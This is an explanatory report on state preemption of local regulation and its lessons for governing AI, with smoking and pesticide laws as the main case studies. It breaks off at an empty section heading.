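# State Preemption of Local Technology Rules and What It Means for Governing AI

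## What state preemption is and when it locks a regime in

State preemption is the use of state law to remove or limit the power of cities and counties to make law on a subject. Congress can also preempt state law. American states have preempted local rules on firearms, tobacco, wages and sick leave, and on technologies including pesticides, municipal broadband networks, ride-hailing, driverless cars, cryptocurrency mines and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Legislatures often acted before anyone could confidently predict what harm the technology would do. Society's ability to respond once harm appears depends partly on which governments still have the power to act.

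### Where local power comes from

The federal Constitution divides power between the national government and the states and does not mention cities. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard account of what this means for cities in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907). A Pennsylvania law let two neighboring cities merge if a majority of their combined voters approved. Pittsburgh wanted to absorb the smaller city of Allegheny, and its voters outnumbered Allegheny's, most of whom voted no. Allegheny residents sued, objecting that they would now pay taxes for Pittsburgh's expensive public works. The Court ruled against them, holding that cities are "convenient agencies" of the state and that the state "at its pleasure may modify or withdraw" any of their powers, with or without their citizens' consent. Any protection a city has from its own state therefore comes from the state constitution.

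For decades state courts read local power narrowly under Dillon's Rule, named for John F. Dillon, a nineteenth-century chief justice of Iowa who thought city governments extravagant and prone to favoritism. According to *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, a city had only the powers that the state expressly granted, those necessarily implied by the grant, and those it could not exist without. When in doubt, courts decided against the city.

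Home rule is power that a state constitution or statute grants to a city or county to govern its own affairs. Missouri was the first state to write it into its constitution, in 1875. Home rule can include initiative, the power to act without first asking the legislature, and immunity, the protection of local laws from state override. Early home-rule provisions offered both, but only for "local" or "municipal" affairs, which judges tended to define narrowly. In 1953 the American Municipal Association proposed a different model, which most home-rule states now follow. Under it, cities may legislate about as widely as the legislature itself, and the legislature may preempt any local law. In such a state, a city council can pass an ordinance on a new technology, and the legislature can void it in the next session by an ordinary majority.

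Some state constitutions make preemption harder. Under the *Constitution of the State of Illinois*, the legislature can take over most subjects by ordinary law if the state itself will exercise the power, but it needs a three-fifths vote in each house to strip home-rule cities of a power the state does not exercise. Ohio's constitution lets cities adopt regulations that do not conflict with "general laws", so a city's power depends heavily on which laws count as general. A state appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on local tobacco rules on home-rule grounds, as Arnold (2025) reported in the *Akron Legal News*. On appeal, the state asked the Ohio Supreme Court to treat any law that applies uniformly across the state as general, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Mixed on Cities' Flavored Tobacco Regulation Power* (2026), and several justices pushed back. The objection, as reported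 in WYSU's *Home rule questions over ban on local flavored tobacco bans* (2026), is that this reading would let the legislature always override a city and make the home-rule amendment meaningless.

Seventeen state constitutions also contain clauses that favor local power, most often by requiring judges to interpret it broadly. The Kansas Supreme Court relied on one in 2019 when it held that the legislature's silence is no longer enough to preempt a city. But a rule for interpreting unclear statutes is of little use to a city when a statute explicitly preempts local law, as statutes increasingly do.

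### Kinds of preemption

In express preemption, a state statute explicitly excludes local law. *Fundamentals of Preemption* (2019), a guide from the public-health law organization ChangeLab Solutions, gives the example of a statute that bars all units of local government from imposing requirements on the sale of tobacco products. In implied preemption, a court concludes that state law excludes local law even though no clause says so. Maryland's highest court reached that conclusion about a county's cigar rules in 2013 because the state already regulated the packaging, sale and distribution of tobacco so thoroughly.

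A separate distinction concerns the room that remains for local law afterward.

- Floor preemption sets a minimum and lets lower governments be stricter. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and states and cities may require more.
- Ceiling preemption forbids lower governments to go further than the higher government's rule. Many states set a minimum wage that no city may exceed.
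- Vacuum preemption removes lower governments' power without putting any substantive rule in its place. Wisconsin forbids its municipalities to pass paid-leave laws and has no such law of its own, an example from the National League of Cities' *Preemption 101* (2020).

Some counts of preemption laws combine ceilings and vacuums. In *Population, demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with state preemption laws*, Pagán, Silver and colleagues (2025) use "ceiling preemption" for any state law that removes or limits local authority, and they note that legislatures often pass such laws without setting a state policy. On that broad definition, 45 states preempted local firearm rules in 2018 and 38 preempted local tobacco rules, both nearly unchanged since 2009. Over the same nine years, the number of states preempting local sick-leave laws rose from one to 23, and the number preempting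 local food and nutrition rules rose from seven to 19. New York was the only state with no preemption law in any of the four fields.

Floors guard against lax rules and ceilings against excessive ones, but *Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee, 2007) argues that the more basic difference is whether other institutions can still act. A floor lets other governments, and courts hearing injury claims, add to the rule and uncover information that the first lawmaker lacked. A ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time, and if that institution is slow, badly informed or too close to the industry, nobody else can correct the mistake. Buzbee was writing about federal law and the states, but the reasoning also applies to a state and its cities.

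The vacuum is the extreme case. Nash (2010), in *Null Preemption*, an early treatment under another name, described one involving greenhouse gases from cars. The Environmental Protection Agency maintained that it had no authority to limit them, and it also refused states the waiver they needed to set their own limits. Nash's main point is that deciding to leave something unregulated, which may well be right, is different from deciding that no other government may judge the matter for itself. A higher government needs to be very sure of its answer before taking that second step. Part of Nash's argument rests on state sovereignty, which cities do not have after *Hunter*. But the need for confidence applies to cities too, and most strongly when the technology is new, because a legislature then has the least reason to be sure.

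Preemption can also restrict cities beyond what the statute's text requires. In 2016, Arizona passed a law that cuts off state funding to any city whose ordinance the attorney general finds preempted. That year, Tempe dropped a plan for paid sick leave after legislators threatened its state funds, as Hodge and Corbett (2016) recount in *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions*. They add that an industry may keep a city from proposing a rule just by claiming it would be preempted. The absence of a local ordinance is therefore weak evidence that no city wanted one.

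States have reasons to want a single rule. A company that works in forty cities would rather learn one set of requirements, and may invest more readily if it knows they will last. Some problems also cross city lines or result from local power itself. In 2017, California limited its cities' authority to refuse certain apartment buildings because local refusals were contributing to a statewide housing shortage. These reasons support a state rule, whether a floor or a ceiling, but they support a vacuum, with no state or local rule, only if having no rule is the right policy everywhere.

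### The Collingridge dilemma

This timing problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument from two conditions. To avoid a technology's harm, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. Early on they can change it but don't know enough, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's own short version begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in an essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

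His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have altered its design or use with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in gasoline. Decades later the damage was plain, but other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing many things at once. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on politics: by the time the risks are clear, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it, and they obstruct control.

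Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem, so he advised making "corrigible" decisions, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also recommended keeping several options open and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes hard to alter. Croy objects that all of this costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on flexibility requires estimating how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge ruled out. Croy's answer is that knowledge comes in degrees, and that some of the paths under development should always be easy to reverse.

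The record is also less bleak than the dilemma suggests. Parson reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lags and then catches up. Governments began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Advocates of control tend to lose at first, but their position improves as the harm becomes easier to demonstrate and the remedies get cheaper. Parson finds this pattern where the mechanism of harm is familiar, such as exhaust from combustion. He expects more trouble where risk depends on how people behave in response to a technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability, and both are true of general-purpose AI.

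A government can catch up with a technology only if it still has the power to regulate when the evidence comes in. An early preemption law takes that power away from cities, and legislators pass it before they have the evidence themselves. Such a law gets a mixed result on Collingridge's test of corrigibility. A mistake is legally easy to fix, because the legislature can repeal the law with the same majority that passed it. The mistake is harder to find, because if no city may try a stricter rule, nobody can compare places that have one with places that do not. By the time repeal comes up, the companies that grew under the law also have reason to defend it. Buzbee warns that concentrated authority "can freeze regulatory developments". Local control can also freeze policy, as California's housing shortage illustrates, so leaving power with cities does not always make mistakes easier to correct.

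### Lock-in, and how to tell it from stability

A regulatory arrangement is locked in when it persists after evidence arrives that would have led lawmakers to choose differently, because changing it is difficult or blocked. Age alone does not prove lock-in. A ban on local rules may stand for thirty years because no serious harm turned up, or because voters looked at the harm and still preferred one rule for the state. Such a ban is stable because people still want it. Under lock-in, something other than preference prevents the change, such as a committee chair who never schedules the repeal bill or an industry with money at stake in the existing rule.

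The definition is hard to apply because no one can observe what a legislature would have done with knowledge it did not have. The evidence has to be indirect, such as what comparable states without preemption did when they learned of the same findings, and how repeal bills fared. What cities do after a repeal can also be informative. If many quickly pass ordinances, the demand probably existed before the repeal. If hardly any use their recovered power, the preemption law may not have been what was preventing local rules.

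Four questions bring the definition to bear on a particular technology.

1. When did local governments lose the power? The date matters in relation to the technology's spread. A law that passes before a product arrives in the state cannot rest on local experience with it.

2. When did the harm become evident? The answer is often a range of years, since suspicion comes before measurement. Counting from the first suspicion would make almost every legislature look slow. Counting from the last holdout's surrender would excuse nearly all of them.

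3. Who else could still act? Preempting cities does not disarm the state, whose legislature can regulate at any time and whose agencies may already have the authority. A federal agency may have it too. When Alabama barred local minimum wages in 2016 without setting one of its own, the federal minimum still applied. Courts can hear damages claims from injured people, although other statutes close off some of these; federal law, for instance, blocks certain suits against makers of medical devices.

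4. Did the power come back, and when? A legislature can repeal the law, a court can strike it down, or the law can run out under a sunset clause, a provision that ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Where power returned, the years between evident harm and its return give a rough measure of the delay. How much harm the delay did depends on whether anyone else with authority used it in the meantime.

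## Smoking restrictions: the best-measured case

Smoking offers better data on state preemption than any newer technology, because federal health officials have counted the laws since the 1990s and researchers have compared states with and without them. Most legislatures that barred local smoking rules also knew about the harm already, which is not the case with the newer technologies. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in nonsmokers, and only about three of the 18 states that barred local smoking rules at the end of 2001 had begun to do so by 1986. The smoking laws are therefore little help in judging how preemption works while a danger is still unknown, but they do show how long states took to return power to local governments once the danger was known.

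### How states took the power away

The first preemptive tobacco law took effect in New Jersey in 1982 and covered only smoking in health-care facilities and practitioners' offices, according to *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999) by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By 1996, 31 states had passed laws that barred local rules on smoking, sales to minors or tobacco marketing.

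The tobacco industry pushed for state preemption of local smoking rules, and CDC cited internal industry documents that listed it as a priority. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) explains that companies had trouble influencing city councils and did better in state capitols, and that they privately worried strong smoking rules would make smoking less acceptable and reduce sales. In public, usually through other organizations, they argued that businesses in neighboring towns needed a "level playing field", that owners should set their own policies, and that restaurants and bars would lose customers. The industry and its allies often introduced a preemption bill shortly after the first cities in a state adopted or considered an ordinance.

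*Preemption in tobacco control* (Siegel, Carol and Jordan, 1997) describes how lobbyists attached preemption clauses to genuine tobacco-control bills. They also used the Synar Amendment, a 1992 federal law that pressed states to stop sales to minors, as an occasion to add such clauses. Consistent with this account, 76 percent of the state laws that preempted local rules on minors' access took effect between July 1993 and July 1996.

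Many of the smoking laws paired preemption with a weak statewide restriction full of exemptions, so they set a ceiling on regulation rather than leaving a vacuum. Health advocates had to decide whether a modest state rule was worth losing local power. Mowery and colleagues write that advocates took several years to agree that it was not, and more states passed preemption laws in the meantime.

### What the 2012 study measured

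Mowery and colleagues were the first to try to estimate these laws' effects nationwide. They chose the end of 2001 because many states still preempted local rules then and no state yet had a comprehensive smoke-free law.

Each state got one point for each of three settings where it barred local smoking rules: government workplaces, private workplaces and restaurants. It got a fourth point if it also barred them in at least one other kind of public place, such as malls or schools. Its score was its points multiplied by the number of years the law had been in force. Florida had all four points for 16 years and scored 64, the highest. Michigan, which preempted only restaurant rules, scored 18 after 18 years, and Mississippi scored 1. The 18 states averaged 37.1.

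The outcomes were the number of local ordinances in each state and responses to a Census Bureau survey from 2001 and 2002. The survey asked indoor workers about smoking rules at work and asked adults whether to ban smoking in six kinds of place. Anyone who wanted a ban in at least four of the six counted as a supporter. A statistical model adjusted the survey comparisons for the strength of state smoking laws, cigarette taxes, tobacco-control funding, region, and people's age, sex, race and marital status.

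| Outcome | States without preemption | States with preemption | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of local ordinances | 80.8 | 34.8 | above 0.05 |
| Indoor workers in smoke-free workplaces | 72.4% | 69.1% | 0.06 |
| Current smokers who favor bans | 44.1% | 35.6% | 0.02 |
| Former smokers who favor bans | 68.7% | 62.8% | 0.06 |
| People who never smoked who favor bans | 77.8% | 72.6% | 0.12 |

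The P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if preemption had no relation to the outcome, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the gap among current smokers clearly meets that standard. Mowery and colleagues suggest that a local fight over an ordinance brings debate and news coverage, and that smokers come to accept the rule after living under it. Residents of a state that preempts local ordinances miss both experiences.

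The gap in the number of ordinances is the largest in the table and the least reliable. California had 706 local ordinances and Massachusetts 471, and without those two the average for states without preemption falls from 80.8 to about 48. The gap also depends on how California is classified. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a state that preempts workplace smoking rules. Moving it to the preempting group in the 2001 data would reverse the gap, to an average of about 70 ordinances in preempting states and 61 elsewhere.

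The workplace gap is small, at 3.3 percentage points. More than two-thirds of indoor workers in preempting states already had smoke-free workplaces, although no state required all workplaces to be smoke-free. Employers could still ban workplace smoking after states barred cities from doing so, and many evidently did.

Because the study compared states at a single point in time, it cannot show that preemption caused any of the differences. Preemption bills may pass more easily in states where smokers already resist restrictions. The adjustments for region and tobacco policy account for some of this, but not for differences in attitudes that came before the law. The comparison could also understate the effect of preemption if the industry sought it where cities had begun to pass ordinances, because some preempting states would then have had stronger local movements than average.

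In a study summarized by Mowery and colleagues, Stark and colleagues made a closer comparison within Oregon, where the preemption law left existing local ordinances in force. Nonsmoking restaurant and bar workers in towns without an ordinance had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies than workers in towns with one. This is good evidence that the missing rules would have protected people, but it doesn't show how many of the preempted towns would have passed them.

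### How city rules become state law

Comprehensive smoking bans began in cities. San Luis Obispo, California, adopted one in 1990, and CDC reports that Delaware became the first state with a comprehensive law for private workplaces, restaurants and bars in 2002. City laws matter elsewhere partly because they produce evidence. CDC's *Preemptive State Smoke-Free Indoor Air Laws* recounts that after Helena, Montana, banned smoking in workplaces and public places in 2002, hospital admissions for heart attacks fell 40 percent in six months, then rebounded when the ordinance was suspended. The 40 percent figure is rough because Helena is small.

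Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, tested whether local rules lead to state ones, using antismoking laws passed between 1975 and 2000 in all 50 states and in cities of more than 50,000 people. Local laws could make a state law more likely through a "snowball effect", in which they show legislators that a policy is popular and workable, and businesses that fear losing customers to the next town ask for one rule everywhere. They could also make a state law less likely through a "pressure valve effect", in which the people who most want the policy get it at home and stop lobbying the state.

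They estimated each state's chance of adopting a law in a given year from the share of its population that local laws already covered. Taking all states together, local laws had no clear effect. The two effects appeared once Shipan and Volden separated states by how professional their legislatures were, meaning how well paid and staffed the members were and how long they met. Their results for restaurant rules show the difference:

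- Where legislators earned no salary, the yearly chance of a state law fell from about 4 percent, with no local rules, to nearly zero when local rules covered half the population.
- In the best-paid legislatures, the same change in local coverage raised the chance from under 2 percent to more than 16 percent.

The pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half the states. Strong health lobbies also seemed to turn local wins into state laws, but in separate tests of each policy, that result held only for limits on selling cigarettes outside full packs.

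In a state with a professional legislature, preemption removes the local trials that legislators learn from and the patchwork of local rules that leads businesses to ask for a statewide one. Either a statewide restriction or a ban on local ones would satisfy the argument for a "level playing field". In a state with a part-time legislature, preemption takes away local rules that were often the only protection residents were likely to get. Blocking local rules might instead send frustrated advocates to the capitol, but Shipan and Volden did not test this. They left the causes of preemption for later work and reported that their results held with or without the preempting states.

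A state that preempts local smoking restrictions can still be influenced by its neighbors. For a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor that adopted a restriction raised the state's odds of adopting one by 59 percent.

### How the power came back

CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws in Government Work Sites* counted 19 states that preempted local smoking rules in at least one of the three main settings at the end of 2004, its highest year-end total. The count was 12 at the end of 2009. Nine states fully restored local power between 2002 and 2008. Except for Oregon's, the start dates below are worked out from the years in force that Mowery and colleagues list. Oregon's start date and the end dates for Illinois and Mississippi come from Chakraborty and colleagues. All the intervals are approximate.

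| State | Preemption began | Power returned | Years | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1986 | 2006 | 20 | Legislature, with a statewide smoking law |
| Iowa | 1990 | 2008 | 18 | Legislature, with a statewide smoking law |
| South Carolina | 1990 | 2008 | 18 | State supreme court |
| Illinois | 1990 | 2005 | 15 | Legislature, repeal alone |
| Nevada | 1991 | 2006 | 15 | Ballot measure, with statewide restrictions |
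| Louisiana | 1993 | 2006 | 13 | Legislature, with a statewide smoking law |
| Delaware | 1994 | 2002 | 8 | Legislature, with a statewide smoking law |
| Mississippi | 2000 | 2007 | 7 | Legislature, with a statewide smoking law |
| Oregon | 2002 | 2007 | 5 | Legislature, with a statewide smoking law |

The median is 15 years. Only Illinois passed a standalone repeal. Elsewhere, legislators and voters mostly restored cities' power when the state adopted its own restrictions, so cities lacked that power in the years when they had the most use for it. South Carolina's supreme court ruled that the state's statute had never preempted local smoking rules, despite a widespread belief that it had. Numerous towns then passed ordinances.

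Courts in New Hampshire in 2003 and Washington in 2005 instead read unclear statutes as preempting local rules. Washington's voters approved a statewide smoking ban that same year, so the loss of local power mattered much less there.

Two states wrote an end date into their preemption laws. Rhode Island's preemption took effect in March 2005 and expired in October 2006. Montana's ran from 2005 to October 2009. In both states, the legislature had tied preemption to temporary exemptions for certain businesses, and the sunset clause ended it without a repeal vote.

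### What cities did afterward

Chakraborty and colleagues followed local tobacco laws from 1999 to 2021. After their states repealed preemption, 27 localities in Illinois passed smoke-free workplace laws, as did at least 15 in Louisiana and 55 in Mississippi. Iowa and Oregon had two each, New Jersey and Delaware one each, and Nevada none. Mississippi is weaker evidence of pent-up demand, because its preemption covered only government buildings and 13 localities had passed workplace laws while it was in force.

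The low numbers have different explanations. Iowa, Oregon, New Jersey and Delaware are all on the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' 2026 list of states with strong statewide smoke-free laws, so their cities had little left to add. Nevada is not on the list, which suggests that something besides preemption limited local rules there.

Across the 18 states that preempted workplace rules at some point, preemption was associated with about 0.37 fewer counties per state adopting a workplace ordinance each year, or roughly one fewer every three years (P = 0.002). Following the same states over time improves on the 2012 design. But the model excludes states that never preempted, and repeals happened during a national surge in smoke-free laws, so some of the increase after repeal probably reflects changing opinion.

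Some local activity continued despite preemption. In five of the 11 states that preempted local workplace smoking rules throughout the period, at least one locality still passed such a rule, often by regulating areas the state had left open. California's cities closed an average of six of the 16 gaps in that state's 1994 smoking law. Richer, whiter and more urban places were more active, so local power also led to uneven protection.

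Five of those 11 states, Florida, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Virginia, are missing from the 2026 list of strong state laws. They come closest to lock-in because their preemption laws date from 1985 to 1994, the evidence of harm is overwhelming, and most comparable states have either restored local power or passed a strong law. Public opinion doesn't easily explain the delay, since 62 percent of adults across all the preempting states favored smoking bans in the 2001–2002 survey. But people who support a ban may not support local control, and legislators may have heard more from opponents. Tennessee has begun to loosen its law, and the city of Gallatin passed a smoke-free ordinance in early 2026, according to the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation.

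In most places, repeal of preemption has not extended beyond smoking rules. CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies* found that between 2000 and 2010, the number of states preempting local advertising rules stayed at 18, while the number preempting youth access rules rose from 21 to 22. CDC suggests that local campaigns on those issues had faded by the time advocates learned that repeal was possible. Colorado repealed its tobacco preemption in 2019, which let cities raise the purchase age and tax tobacco, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022). But Dobbs, Chadwick and colleagues (2023), in *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*, found that the number of states with preemption in their minimum-age laws had risen from 19 to 26 in about a decade.

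E-cigarettes are the closest parallel in this history to the newer technologies. They reached American stores around 2007, so no one yet knows the effects of decades of use. By 2022, 25 states had laws that preempted stricter local rules on e-cigarettes, according to Chakraborty and colleagues.

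## Pesticides: state bans on local rules after 1991

The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1991 that federal law left local governments free to regulate pesticides. Most states have barred their cities and counties from doing so, and many passed their bans soon after the ruling. These bans usually cover pesticides as a category, so they apply to chemicals whose dangers scientists recognized only after the bans passed, and to some that were not yet on sale at the time.

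### A town's spraying permit

In September 1985, the town board of Casey, Wisconsin, population 404, began to require a permit for spraying pesticides from the air or applying them on land open to the public. Applicants had to file 60 days ahead, and violators faced fines of up to $5,000. As Rutrick (1993) recounts in *Local Pesticide Regulation Since Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier*, a landowner named Ralph Mortier wanted to clear 200 acres with herbicide and plant conifers. The town refused to let him spray from the air and limited where he could spray on the ground. He sued, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that federal law preempted the ordinance.

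That law was the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register most pesticides and approve their labels before companies may sell them. One clause lets a "State" regulate the sale or use of a registered pesticide, as long as it does not permit anything FIFRA prohibits. Another bars states from requiring labels that differ from the federal ones. Neither clause mentions cities. When Congress rewrote the act in 1972, the House and Senate agriculture committees opposed any local role, while the Senate Commerce Committee wanted to authorize local rules explicitly. The final text did not settle the matter.

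In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the town. Under the Court's test, a federal statute displaces local health and safety rules only if that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose." The Court found no such purpose in FIFRA, which is silent on local regulation and has a divided legislative history. It also held that FIFRA leaves room for other rules, since the act has no permit system for using pesticides and takes no account of local climate or water supplies. FIFRA is therefore a floor for pesticide use, where local governments can add stricter rules, and a ceiling for labels, where they cannot.

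The reasoning that saved Casey's ordinance also allowed the state to override it. In its *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*, the Justice Department cited *Hunter*, the 1907 case that described cities as agencies of the state. If cities are parts of a state, it argued, then a federal law that recognizes state authority leaves each state to decide how to divide that authority. The Court agreed and left the division to the states' "absolute discretion", so a state could either let its towns regulate pesticides or forbid them to do so.

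### The coalition and its model bill

Within eleven days of the decision, 92 people from more than 60 trade associations met to plan a response. By the end of July they had named themselves the Coalition for Sensible Pesticide Policy, and by November the coalition had about 130 members, including lawn-care companies, chemical manufacturers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Rutrick describes a campaign at the local, state and federal levels.

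The coalition's allies in Congress introduced a bill to exclude local governments from FIFRA's definition of "State," but it did not become law. The federal government had filed a brief supporting the town, but in 1992 EPA told Congress that FIFRA should prohibit local rules unless a state chose to allow them.

The coalition circulated a model bill, which is draft legislation that an interest group writes for legislators in many states to introduce. The bill barred any city, town, county or other political subdivision from adopting or keeping rules on the sale or use of pesticides. Nearly every state already licensed pesticide applicators, so preemption made state rules a ceiling on that subject. Only about half the states required any notice of spraying, so in the others preemption left a vacuum, with neither state nor local notice rules. Of the 27 states that had taken up the issue by June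 1992, 13 had passed preemption laws, eight had rejected them, and six were undecided. Washington State's House rejected a bill after farm chemicals, apparently used legally, contaminated wells in one county.

The industry also fought individual ordinances. In the fall of 1991, Missoula, Montana, voted on whether to require property owners to post warning signs 24 hours before applying pesticides. The city took all its drinking water from one aquifer, part of which pesticides had already contaminated. Opponents spent more than $40,000, largely on radio and television commercials, with only $50 coming from local contributors, and voters rejected the ordinance.

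Pesticide Action Network, an advocacy group, says that 43 states adopted preemption laws, many in the industry's exact words. *Will State, Local Pesticide Bans Make More News*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, gives the same number for states that ban stricter local rules "in some way". Recent industry counts are slightly higher. *Preemption discussions to take center stage at Legislative Day*, from the trade magazine PCT, puts the number at 45, and *Virginia PMPs Bring the Case for Preemption to Capitol Hill* (2026) lists six states without preemption, which leaves 44. The totals probably differ because some states preempt by court ruling. Courts had already found implied preemption in Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and New Hampshire before 1991.

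### Why some states adopted it

The coalition's campaign explains why so many states considered the same bill at once, but not why only some passed it. In *Harmony in Horticulture*, an Auburn University dissertation, Naher (2025) studied adoption in all 50 states from 1989 to 2016. The study used competing-risk analysis, a form of survival analysis that estimates how soon different kinds of events happen to members of a group and which traits speed them up.

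The governor's party was a weak predictor of whether a state banned local pesticide rules. Stronger predictors were party control of the legislature, one party's control of the whole state government, industry influence and the professionalism of the legislature. States also tended to follow their neighbors and the states they competed with economically. Naher emphasizes the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of legislators and businesses that distributes model bills. These findings are correlations, and industry influence is hard to separate from the importance of farming, which gives legislators their own reasons to want uniform rules.

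Centner and Heric (2019), in *Anti-community state pesticide preemption laws prevent local governments from protecting people*, ask whether these laws are a reasonable way to handle pesticides' benefits and harms to people other than the user. They argue that a state with a mix of farms, suburbs and recreation areas may do better if local governments handle selected matters, and they want legislatures to repeal preemption. Their argument is based on a discussion of the tradeoffs and does not establish how much harm local rules would have prevented.

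### Maryland, where the bills failed

Maryland is a comparison case because its preemption bills came very close to passing. Judge Robert Zarnoch's 2019 opinion in *Montgomery County, Maryland v. Complete Lawn Care, Inc., et al.* gives the details.

| Year | What the bill would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Gave the state agriculture secretary sole authority; amended to keep existing local rules | House rejected it, 72–52 |
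| 1993 | Sent new, stricter local rules to a board of three state secretaries; amended to spare places that already had ordinances | Senate passed it, 42–5; House rejected it, 70–65 |
| 1994 | Enlarged the board to five; amended to exempt Montgomery County | House vote fell three short of the 71 needed; a motion to reconsider failed by one |

Delegates from Baltimore City and the large counties with home-rule charters defeated all three. Maryland is only one state, but the three-vote margin makes it a more useful comparison than a state where preemption was never likely to pass, because its legislature was nearly as willing to preempt as the legislatures that did.

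Maryland's counties kept the power to regulate pesticides but made modest use of it for two decades. Montgomery County passed a law in 1985 requiring warnings about pesticides, but a federal court blocked it until the *Mortier* decision allowed local pesticide rules. In October 2015 the county restricted which pesticides anyone could use on lawns, playgrounds and the grounds of children's facilities, on both private and county property. It generally allowed only those that met organic standards or that EPA classed as minimum-risk, with exceptions for farming, invasive species and disease-carrying insects, among other things.

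Lawn companies, a pesticide trade association and some residents sued. A county judge ruled for them in 2017, writing that Maryland counties had "an insatiable appetite to tamper with existing state laws". The state's intermediate appellate court reversed in 2019. It reasoned that the legislature had probably not meant to preempt local ordinances by implication, because it had rejected preemption three years in a row while knowing that such ordinances existed. It also noted that certain counties had held authority to regulate pesticides near the Chesapeake Bay for decades, with no record of confusion. If three more delegates had voted yes in 1994 and the bill had become law, Montgomery County would have been exempt, but most other counties would have needed a state board's approval for any such rule.

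### One regulator or many

The industry's main argument is that pesticide regulation takes scientific expertise that small governments cannot afford. The sponsors of the 1991 federal bill also warned of 83,000 different sets of rules, one for each local government in the country, and argued that overregulation could harm public health by hampering mosquito control. In its *Federal Legislative Update*, the National Pest Management Association (NPMA) objects to local rules because one applicator may work in several counties in a day. AmericanHort (2026), a horticulture trade group, adds that under preemption, state legislatures and agencies can still be stricter than EPA, and cities still control their own parks and school grounds.

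The figure of 83,000 includes every government that could have passed a rule, but industry representatives estimated in 1992 that about a hundred local jurisdictions had pesticide controls or were considering them. Beyond Pesticides, an advocacy group, put the number of communities with restrictions at nearly 200 in 2023. Most states had preempted local rules by then, so that count cannot show how many communities would have had restrictions without preemption. Even 200 sets of rules would be a nuisance for a company that had to follow several of them.

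Expertise matters most when a city wants to ban a chemical outright. Requiring a sign on a treated lawn takes little toxicology, and town officials may know better than anyone where the wells are. The coalition's model wording covered all of these rules. Iowa's narrower arrangement gave local governments a part in setting notice rules and scheduling pesticide applications. In Wisconsin, environmentalists, the turf industry and officials drafted a compromise that offered stricter state rules, written with local input, in exchange for preempting local rules on commercial landscaping. It would have answered the objection to a patchwork of local rules without leaving the subject unregulated.

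The argument for a single expert regulator also depends on the regulator acting on what it learns. Zarnoch noted in his opinion that Maryland's agriculture department opposed tougher pesticide controls as "anti-agriculture". Congress told EPA in 1972 to re-examine the pesticides already on the market, and by 1986 the agency had reregistered none of the 50,000 products involved.

### What scientists learned later

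Scientists had known since the 1960s that pesticides could harm people and wildlife, so the legislators who passed preemption laws knew about the general danger. They knew much less about particular products, and most of the evidence on three of the best-known ones came after the first laws passed.

EPA first registered Roundup, whose traditional active ingredient is the weedkiller glyphosate, in 1974, and has consistently concluded that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer in humans. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. Hjelmaas notes in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union share EPA's view. The disagreement arises partly because the cancer agency judges whether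 a substance can cause cancer, while regulators also weigh the doses people receive. Given this disagreement, a legislature may keep preemption simply because it believes EPA, so glyphosate is weak evidence of lock-in.

The evidence against chlorpyrifos, an insecticide in use since the 1960s, is stronger. Manufacturers agreed with EPA in 2000 to end nearly all household uses, largely to protect children. In 2011 Columbia University researchers reported that New York City children with higher exposure before birth had lower IQ and working-memory scores at age seven. EPA still called the evidence on brain development unresolved in 2020, partly because it did not have the study's raw data. EPA ended use on food crops in 2021, but a federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2023. Because most remaining use was on farms, a city's lawn ordinance would have done little to limit it. A county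 rule that kept spraying away from schools might have done more, but most states no longer allowed counties to pass one.

Neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that Zarnoch describes as particularly harmful to bees, are the pesticide case closest to the Collingridge problem. When EPA registered the first one in 1994, at least 13 states had already barred local pesticide rules, so their legislatures had ruled out local control before the product was on the market. Experiments over the next two decades linked neonicotinoids to poorer navigation and reproduction in bees, and the European Union banned outdoor use of three of them in 2018. Researchers still disagree about how much they contribute to honeybee losses, since mites and disease also kill colonies. Montgomery County's 2015 ordinance restricted neonicotinoids on county land, and AmericanHort's account suggests that a city under preemption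 could do the same on its own land. Maryland's legislature passed its own neonicotinoid provisions in 2016.

### Who could act instead

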